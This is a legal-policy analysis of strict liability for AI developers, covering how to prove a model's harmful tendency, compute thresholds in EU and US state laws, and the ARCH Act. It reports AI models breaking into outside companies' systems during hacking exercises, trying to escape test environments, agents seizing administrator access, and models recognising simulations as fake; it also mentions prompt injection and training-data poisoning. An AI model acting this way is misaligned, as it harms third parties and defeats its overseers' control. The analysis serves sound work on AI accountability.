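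Outside audits could provide more independent evidence, but their usefulness depends on their scope. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their agreement with the company excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which is the most important thing to establish in a known-tendency claim. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents, so that audit may be more useful to a court.

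### What counts as normal for a model

To measure the behaviour more systematically, Anthropic ran eight of its models through simulated situations. One set reproduced parts of the hacking exercises and gave the model no permitted way to succeed. Another set involved ordinary software and data work that the model couldn't finish without getting past the limits of its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment in ordinary work |
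|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about three times as often as the average for the other seven models. With 150 runs, chance could move its score by only about 6 percentage points either way. The stranger in the October example could fairly call that abnormal. But in ordinary work, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the worst. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked.

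A victim has to describe a model's tendency broadly enough to cover the harm but narrowly enough that the tendency still seems unusual. "Attacks outsiders during hacking exercises" makes Mythos 5 look abnormal, but would not cover a coding agent that deletes a customer's database. "Ignores limits when it can't finish a task" would cover the deletion, but several models do that in more than half of runs, so it starts to look normal.

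All eight models in the table come from one company. If the category is frontier models generally, the break-ins at OpenAI, Meta and Google help Anthropic, because they suggest that a capable model in a badly isolated hacking test will often attack whatever it can reach. None of the four companies would then be strictly liable, by the same reasoning that defeated the claim of the farmer injured by a ram. A victim might answer that a normal model stops once the target is clearly real, as Gemini reportedly did three times, and that Mythos 5 was abnormal because it carried on. But only Google's own account supports the comparison with Gemini.

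A legislature could avoid this by comparing a model with a competent person doing the same job. Anthropic conceded in its July report that the effort involved would probably have made a human participant realise that the package was going onto the real internet. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence also avoids comparing models with one another. Under that rule, a case could reach the jury if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, even if every competing model behaved the same way.

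### How often is often enough

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs of the simulated exercise. The rates differ so much partly because most of the 141,006 runs probably never gave a model both an open route to the internet and a reason to use it. A model can therefore cause harm in very few runs overall and still have a strong tendency to do so in the situations that prompt it.

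Anthropic warns that the absolute rates in the simulation are likely to be too high. The AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The comparison between models is more reliable, although it also depends on the design of the test.

A developer can nevertheless learn more about a model from one incident than an owner can learn about a dog from one bite, because the developer can return the model to the point just before the harm and run it again. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the moment it committed to publishing the package, the model went ahead in about 77% of replays. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never did so from the same starting point. Replays can also cast doubt on a good record. The internal research model stopped on its own in the real incident, but it stopped within the next ten actions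 in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic concedes that the original stop may have been lucky.

A replay is possible only if someone has kept the model. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. But OpenAI had moved the weights to restricted storage, so a court could presumably order a replay.

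No legal rule sets the rate that amounts to a tendency, and a single number would be hard to defend because the number of incidents also depends on how much a model is used. At a break-in rate of one in 23,500, there would be about four break-ins a year if customers ran 100,000 similar jobs annually, and about 400 if they ran ten million. A workable rule might be that a model has a tendency if it does significantly worse than comparable models on a fixed test, with real incidents as evidence that the test measures something that matters.

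### New versions and altered copies

When the developer releases a new version, the victim has to show that the earlier version's record still applies. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs of the hacking exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In ordinary work, the rate fell from 59% to 0%. A court that treated the two versions as the same individual would be right to expect severe harm in some runs of the hacking exercise, but apparently wrong to expect it in ordinary work.

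One model's record is a poor guide to the behaviour of another with the same ancestry, because later training can change behaviour a great deal. Opus 4.8 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a copy that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Whoever retrained the model might have had good reason to expect this, even if the original's developer had none.

OpenAI's actions give mixed evidence on whether one model's record should count against related models. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model gained administrator access to the software store with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's report describes this model as part of the same family as Astra, its next planned release, but distinct from Astra because its later training was different. A lawyer defending Astra could make the same argument. Yet when OpenAI shut down the research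 model behind the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped training and using models derived from it, which suggests that it thought they might share the problem.

A sensible rule would presume that a known tendency carries over to new versions and retrained copies until the developer shows otherwise, much like Maryland's presumption about dogs that have injured someone. The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is

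(1 − p)^n

which falls to about 5% when n is 3/p. Thirty clean runs would be good evidence that a model misbehaves less than 10% of the time in a provocative simulation. Showing that it breaks into strangers' systems less often than once in 23,500 ordinary test runs would take about 70,000 clean runs.

When a model's weights are open, the presumption would fall on whoever retrains and runs the copy, at least if the original developer had published the incident, because someone who downloads a model with a public record of break-ins has reason to know about them. If the developer kept the record secret, the downloader would have no such reason, and it would seem unfair to let the developer escape the presumption because it no longer controls the copy.

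Identity is much easier to establish when the same model has two names, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The record of one should count as the record of the other. This holds even though Fable 5 has classifiers, just as a keeper who muzzles a dog still knows that it bites.

### Tendency and capability

A capability is what a model can do, and a tendency is what it is likely to do in given circumstances. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but not how often it will do so unasked. Models with similar capabilities can also have different tendencies. The internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 but spent far more effort testing whether the internet was real.

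A model's tendency to cause harm depends more on its set-up than its skill does. OpenAI found in early experiments that models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions from its public products. These changes don't remove the model's skill. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

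Existing tests, though flawed, therefore measure capability better than they measure a model's tendency to cause harm. A tester can find out whether a model can exploit a browser by checking whether the exploit works, but testing whether it would attack a stranger requires a convincing simulation of one. In every simulated run where an Anthropic model did something severely harmful, it correctly described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The simulation can't distinguish a model that would attack real companies from one that would attack only pretend ones. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence because the victims were real, but apart from the mass attack on Hugging Face, the companies have disclosed only a handful of them.

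## Training compute, developer size and number of users

Legislators have mostly used training compute instead of a model's record or its capability scores. A record takes time to build up, and two honest testers can get very different scores for the same capability. A developer knows the training compute before it releases a model and can usually predict it before training starts. Because the count doesn't depend on testing, a developer can't lower it by testing less thoroughly.

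### Counting the operations in a training run

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are also called weights, and the active ones are those the model uses to process a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Jared Kaplan and colleagues made this estimate well known in a 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale.

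A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is just under 10^26, the threshold in several US laws.

An auditor can check the formula against hardware records. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, carries out perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A cluster of 25,000 would need about 111 days for this run. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost roughly $130 million, an expense that a company would struggle to hide from an auditor.

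The compute count still depends on which training the law includes. Davis Polk's *California Governor Signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* says that California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers put this later training at 10 to 20% of a model's total compute. If the share was 10% for the model above, its total would be about 1.07 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

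Ball and Ramakrishnan list other choices that lawmakers have to make. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a run that repeated 5% of its work would also cross the threshold if the law counted the repetition. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, which also takes compute. If models eventually keep learning while customers use them, training may never end. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that each of these questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently, so a model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

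They also point out that no research shows a catastrophe becomes likely at 10^26. The figure gained prominence through SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill's supporters meant the threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Like Germany's 20 km/h limit, the figure could still be a useful proxy if it stays related to the danger.

### The thresholds in current law

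The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
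- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses;
- the number of registered end-users.

This list includes nearly every property that scholars have suggested for sorting AI systems, apart from a record of harm. It doesn't assign weights to the properties, just as the second Restatement doesn't assign weights to its six factors.

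Under California's SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded this threshold at the time. Most of the law's duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

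New York has moved towards California's approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The 2026 amendments replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Illinois then based SB 315 largely on the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical.

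| Law | Compute line | Company condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

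Congress may replace the state rules. A draft federal bill from June 2026 follows them closely but applies a revenue threshold even to the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

All of these thresholds trigger regulatory duties, not strict liability. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. SB 53's statement of purpose refers to developers "taking due care", a phrase associated with negligence law. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft's summary notes that the Illinois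 Act gives injured people no right to sue under it. Someone hurt by a model above 10^26 FLOP therefore has the same tort claim as someone hurt by a model below it, although a breach of these duties could help either of them prove carelessness.

The laws differ in how easily officials can change their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. An earlier version of California's bill let the Attorney General adjust its definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and send its recommendations to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, nevertheless lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces in applying the law.

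### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that a 10^26 threshold by itself misses some capable models and left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

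Outsiders had mostly guessed too high, which shows that the formula is of little use without knowing N and D. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had earlier estimated the original training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 and that the Mythos and Fable models were above it. If so, the legal line falls between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which the Firefox exploit test also separates. Compute would then have been a good proxy for hacking ability, though only within one company and for models released within a few months of each other.

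The relationship weakens as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

a year later, and about 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. It would drop below 10^25 after roughly 15 months, so the change Anthropic recommends makes up for only about 15 months of progress. An annual review that has to lead to a new statute could easily take that long.

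Efficiency would matter less if a law could measure what training achieved instead of the compute it used. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to agree on limits. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out drawbacks. Anthropic's data show one of them, that loss doesn't always track capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement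 learning, which may bring safety problems of its own.

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute someone spends when running it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For the model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, the 100 million tokens that the AI Security Institute allowed for each attempt on its simulated network would take

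2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP

or less than a millionth of the training compute. An attacker could multiply that budget by ten, and perhaps succeed where the shorter attempt failed, without affecting the figure that the law looks at.

Distillation creates another gap, because a small "student" model trained on the answers of a large one often keeps much of the larger model's skill. Training a student with 4 × 10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own computing cost more than $5 million. That minimum excludes hobbyists, but it also excludes any student that becomes cheap to train, and such models will presumably spread furthest.

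### Ordinary models above the line

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Chips get cheaper and companies keep building larger clusters, so in a few years, models that seem unremarkable by then may exceed 10^26. According to a projection published on JD Supra, about 30 models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. SB 1047's sponsors tried to limit the problem by also requiring a training cost of at least $100 million.

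24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that he puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's disclosure came four days after he made this comparison. If most Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, the threshold is less than ten times below them. His point about smaller companies still has some merit, since 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million at the chip prices used above, though a revenue condition would exempt most start-ups.

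LawAI, a research institute, expects any threshold to become wrong by default. It thinks a single threshold could both cover large systems that have proved harmless and miss small ones that are harmful.

These two kinds of error have different consequences for a liability rule than for a regulatory one. Safety frameworks and audits cost money even if a model never hurts anyone, while strict liability costs little unless the model causes harm. If a low compute line covers a translation model that causes $20,000 of expected harm a year, strict liability would cost its developer about that much, plus some insurance and legal fees, which is little for a company that spent millions on training. But if a high line misses a model that can shut down a power grid, the victims have to prove negligence. A legislature could therefore reasonably choose a lower compute line for liability than for regulation.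 The main cost would fall on developers whose harmless models insurers can't distinguish from dangerous ones.

The EU's use of a presumption suggests a way to reduce that burden. A model trained with compute above the threshold could fall under strict liability unless its developer shows that it lacks the dangerous capability. This would give the developer a reason to test thoroughly, but also a reason to choose a weak test. Using compute as a filter would spare everyone from testing thousands of small models.

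### Sorting by company instead of by model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to apply to companies rather than models, so regulators would not need to measure models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They define this research as work aimed at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can.

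Part of their argument, made by Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is that developers make small changes to a model's weights almost every week, whereas the list of leading companies changes slowly. US law treats banks and drug companies differently for a similar reason. Regulators approve each drug separately because a drug stays the same once it leaves the factory. A sound financial product can become risky overnight because of what the bank does elsewhere, so regulators supervise the bank.

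Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its monitoring, or it might run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful agent with no dangerous biological knowledge working alongside a weak model that has some. The attack on Hugging Face fits their argument fairly well. The agents were copies of two different models, and a company-based rule would have applied to OpenAI without anyone calculating either model's training compute.

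LawAI took the opposite view when it commented on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53. It agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are for now preferable to thresholds based on the developer. In its view, a threshold should correlate with the risk that the policy addresses, and spending does so only loosely. Efficiency gains also weaken spending thresholds, as they do compute thresholds, because a sixfold gain would let a newcomer reproduce a $1 billion training programme for about $170 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that the newcomer would no longer be at the frontier by then, and that regulators most need to learn about dangers where they first appear. That is a good answer for a law meant to gather evidence, but it doesn't help a person injured by a model that was at the frontier last year.

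The mismatch would be worse if a legislature applied the idea to liability, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose. A large company would be strictly liable for its spelling checker, while a start-up that sold a hacking agent would be liable only for negligence. Animal law, by contrast, classes tigers as a dangerous kind of animal no matter who keeps them.

Company size is more relevant to whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes. A developer with $50 million in revenue would go bankrupt long before paying a $5 billion judgment. This is a reason to require insurance from small developers, but not to exempt them from strict liability, as a revenue condition would.

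Requiring both size and compute, as California does for most duties, leaves two gaps. Suppose three developers each finish a model with equally strong hacking skills:

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | All of the law's duties apply |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Only the duties for every frontier developer apply |
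| C | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | The model is not a frontier model |

If strict liability followed the same conditions, only people harmed by A would benefit. C might have better researchers. B's revenue could be low because it has raised billions from investors and hasn't started selling anything. A test based on research spending would handle that case better. It would probably make more sense for a liability rule to require either condition rather than both, with a lower compute threshold for all developers and a separate duty on large companies for harm their models cause in internal use.

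### How many people use the model

Neither compute nor company size measures how widely people use a model. The EU treats reach as a separate criterion. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, it presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold for them. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't by itself classify a model as posing systemic risk, because the Commission still has to weigh reach with the other criteria.

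The number of users matters because a failure that is rare in any one session happens regularly across enough sessions. If a model causes serious harm in one session out of every ten million, and each user has 300 sessions a year, it will on average cause serious harm about once a year for every 33,000 users.

| Users | Sessions a year | Expected harmful failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.03, or one every 33 years |
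| 100,000 | 30 million | 3 |
| 100 million | 30 billion | 3,000, or about eight a day |

A tester would need about 30 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing this failure once, which is more than any realistic amount of testing before release. The service with 100 million users has that many sessions in about nine hours, so its developer could learn of the problem on the first day and would find it hard to call later failures unforeseeable.

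Under negligence, scale also raises the standard of care. If each failure costs the victim $10,000, the smallest service causes $300 of expected harm a year and the largest causes $30 million. A $10 million fix that halves the failure rate would prevent $150 of harm a year at the smallest service and $15 million at the largest. Under Hand's formula, the large developer must therefore make the fix but the small one need not, even though both run the same model. The remaining $15 million a year is residual risk, which only strict liability would shift from the victims to the developer.

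Having more sessions doesn't make each one more dangerous. Before the fix, the expected harm is a tenth of a cent per session at every scale, and the benefits also grow with the number of sessions. A court asking whether the activity carries a high degree of risk could answer no if it looked at one session but yes if it looked at the year's total. The total seems the better measure when one company controls every copy of the model, because thousands of failures may come from a single decision about how to train it, whereas thousands of car accidents a year come from drivers making separate choices.

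Identical copies of a model can also fail at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone hides instructions on a web page that an AI agent will read, or plants malicious text in a model's training data to cause a malfunction later. They compare a widely used model to a large bank, because one successful attack could affect businesses throughout the economy even if the model itself has no catastrophic abilities. Suppose the largest service has a 0.3% chance each year of suffering such an attack, which would harm a million users. The expected number of victims is again 3,000 a year, but most years have none, and an insurer that could easily cover eight small claims a day might be unable to cover a million in a week.

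Wide use therefore strengthens the economic argument for strict liability, but it weakens the legal one in the United States, where common usage counts against calling an activity abnormally dangerous under section 20 of the Restatement. If a court accepted that a model with 100 million users was pervasive, its developer would escape strict liability despite causing 100,000 times as many injuries as the developer with 1,000 users. EU law treats reach as a reason for more duties, and a US statute that used the number of users to sort AI systems in the same way would have to override the courts' common-usage rule explicitly.

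Users are hard to count. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users has been disputed, and a statute would have to specify how to count someone with two accounts or one visit a year. A business customer may also serve many other users. The maker of the coding tool Cursor could be a single registered customer of Anthropic, although thousands of firms like PocketOS use Anthropic's model through Cursor. Nobody can count the users of a model whose weights are free to download. Counting sessions or tokens would measure exposure better than counting accounts, and a company that hosts its own model already records tokens for billing.

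A user threshold would also apply too late for some of the most dangerous systems. Mythos 5 was released only to a small group of vetted organisations, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers.

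## Liability bills and the systems they would cover

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for state legislatures called the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act. Strict liability under the act would depend on a system's training compute, breadth of ability and dangerous capability, and on the size of the harm. The act has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The European Parliament in 2020 and legislators in Rhode Island have also proposed strict liability, each for a different set of systems. The best-documented bills in Congress would require some kind of fault.

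### Four filters

A victim who wants to rely on the ARCH Act has to get through four filters.

| Filter | What it applies to | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Before release |
| Ability in at least two cognitive domains | The model | Before release |
| Capability to cause catastrophic harm | The model | Open to dispute before an accident |
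| Actual catastrophic harm | The accident | Only afterwards |

The compute threshold applies to the company, not to the model that did the damage. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a frontier AI developer is someone who has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model. The figure is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. The definition of a frontier AI model contains no compute figure, so a company that has done one very large run is covered for its smaller models too.

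The Future of Life Institute's own summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes a different rule, which covers only models that themselves took more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that line, so they would be exempt under the summary but covered under the bill's text if Anthropic has ever done a single run above it. The text's rule seems better because, at least for the largest companies, it avoids most of the problem of models becoming capable with less compute.

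The two-domain filter excludes very few systems. The bill's examples of domains are language, reasoning, analysis and planning, and almost any modern language model does some of each.

A further sentence is meant to exclude narrow tools, but it relies on a term the bill never defines. It provides that a model built and used only for one well-defined task, in a constrained environment, is not a "high-capability AI model". The numbered definitions skip from (3) to (5), so one may have been left out. Because the sentence is part of the definition of a frontier AI model, a court would probably treat the two terms as equivalent. Read literally, though, the exclusion would affect only the rules on published weights and exempt parties, which use the undefined term, and not the main liability rule, which refers to frontier models.

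### The capability test

The third filter requires a model to be capable of causing harm as grave as the fourth filter describes. The bill doesn't name a test, a tester or a pass mark. It also doesn't specify whether the model should be judged with its safeguards on, or which tools it should have. A developer trying to classify its model before release would face the same difficulties that Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, whose biology results supported different conclusions, and would have no threshold to compare its own results with.

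After an accident, the third filter excludes almost nobody who has got through the fourth. If a court finds that a model caused 100 deaths, the model was evidently capable of causing them. The bill's definition of catastrophic harm includes cumulative harm, so a court would probably reject a developer's objection that its chatbot contributed to 100 separate deaths over a year but could never have killed 100 people at once.

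The bill allows state attorneys general to seek injunctions, so a court could apply the capability test to a model before it has hurt anyone. However, the bill doesn't forbid developing or releasing a frontier model, so it's unclear what the court would prohibit.

### Sorting by the size of the harm

The fourth filter applies to accidents rather than AI systems. An accident meets it by causing 100 deaths, substantial physical injury or illness in 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill gives no number for disruption. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, frontier development is ultra-hazardous, "but only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. This is an odd way to think about danger, because blasting is dangerous even when nobody gets hurt, which is why the law can classify it beforehand.

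The bill's text again differs from the summary. Section 5(a) declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous under the state's common law, without any condition about harm, and section 8 preserves every common-law claim. The family of one person killed by a frontier model could argue that the legislature has settled the dispute over the doctrine, so ordinary common-law strict liability covers their case. The developer would reply that the bill's stated purpose is limited to catastrophes, and would probably win. But a legislature that meant to leave small accidents to negligence should say so in section 5(a).

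US nuclear law already sorts by outcome, through its category of extraordinary nuclear occurrences. One advantage of this approach is that courts can count deaths far more reliably than they can measure a model's abilities. It also limits strict liability to disasters, which may make the ARCH Act easier to pass. Nuclear operators have to carry insurance, but the ARCH Act requires none, even though the harms it covers are the most likely to bankrupt whoever caused them.

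The main weakness of basing strict liability on the size of an accident, as the ARCH Act would, is that size is poor evidence of residual risk. Carelessness can cause an enormous disaster, and even a careful developer can cause a small accident that no precaution would have prevented. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 60 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 600, despite reasonable care. Each adds 0.6 expected deaths a year. The Act would make the developer strictly liable for the larger accident only, so victims' families would bear the losses from half of the expected deaths.

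Pooling makes the threshold easier to reach but creates other problems. Deaths and injuries count towards the total if they come from one event, or from one or more of the same developer's models over any twelve months. A developer whose frontier chatbot causes eight deaths a month reaches 96 in a year and faces only negligence claims, but at nine a month it reaches 108 and is strictly liable for all of them. Because the hundredth death also changes the rule for the previous 99, a family bereaved in January might not know until December which rule applies, although the bill gives them six years to sue after discovering the injury.

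To win, the January family would also need evidence that the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths, each with its own facts and medical records. A class action or an investigation by the attorney general would help. The developer may be the only party that knows how many complaints it has received.

The wording of the pooling rule has some odd results. Deaths count if any of the developer's AI models caused them, but strict liability covers only harm from its frontier models. If a company's driving software, which is not a frontier model, killed 60 people in a year and its chatbot, which is one, killed 40, the chatbot's victims could apparently claim strict liability because the driving deaths count toward the threshold, but the families of the 60 could not. The bill pools property damage over twelve months but doesn't mention combining damage from several models, so two models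 that each did $600 million of damage might not reach the threshold.

Anthropic's draft federal bill also sets a threshold based on the size of harm, but uses it to decide when the government may intervene. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the threshold is met when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. An official using that power would have to predict the harm, and so would face all the measurement problems that the ARCH Act avoids by waiting for the harm to happen.

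### Published weights and companies further down the chain

Under a separate rule in the ARCH Act, developers that publish a model's weights are strictly liable for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from someone's use of the weights, or from a model derived from them, within five years of release. The rule is inconsistent with the argument that publishing weights is only a sale, and it would give victims someone to sue when an anonymous downloader causes a disaster.

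The open-weight rule is also, strangely, more lenient than the main rule. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers is liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes, foreseeable or not, with no five-year limit. The open-weight rule therefore gives less protection against a developer that has given up control of its model. The institute may have meant this rule to extend liability to modified copies without restricting it for the original. If so, the five-year limit would have no effect on unmodified copies, because the main rule would still cover them after five years. A court would have to choose between the two readings.

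When several frontier developers have worked on a model, they are jointly and severally liable, and any developer that pays can seek contributions from the others. Deployers, cloud companies, users and accredited universities are exempt under the Act if a frontier developer doesn't control them, though they can still be sued for negligence. A frontier developer can't use a contract to make its customers cover what it owes under the Act. The Future of Life Institute justifies this by pointing to contracts that pass liability to companies with little ability to test the model.

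Even if only one state adopted the Act, it could apply to harm far outside that state. It applies if a victim lives in the state, if the harm happens there, or if the model was available there. A blackout in Japan would qualify, at least on paper, if people in the enacting state could use the model that caused it.

### The European Parliament's list

The European Parliament took almost the opposite approach. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation that would make operators strictly liable for high-risk AI systems, whatever the size of the accident. The resolution defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomously operating system to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. How significant that potential was would depend on four things:

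- the severity of the possible harm;
- the degree of autonomy in the system's decisions;
- the likelihood that the risk would materialise;
- the manner and context of use.

Courts would not have had to weigh these factors, because an annex was to list every high-risk system and the critical sectors that used them. The Commission would review the list at least every six months. An early draft by Axel Voss, the member in charge of the file, listed drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. Operators would have known from the list beforehand which rule applied to them, much as keepers do from Britain's schedule of dangerous wild animals. But such a list can quickly become outdated. In 2020 Voss was thinking mainly of machines that move, and none of those entries would cover a language model that breaks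 into other companies' computers.

The operators liable for a system would have been those who control the risk of running it and benefit from it. They included "backend" operators, which define a system's features and continuously provide data and support. A company hosting its own model could qualify, but one that published its weights and then stopped supporting them probably could not. Operators of unlisted systems would have been liable for fault and would have had to show that they had taken proper care.

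The proposal required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance but capped their liability. They would owe at most €2 million in total for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system, and victims would share that amount if their losses exceeded it. If 100 people died, that would be an average of €20,000 for each. The cap made the risk insurable but left the proposal nearly useless for the catastrophes that the ARCH Act addresses.

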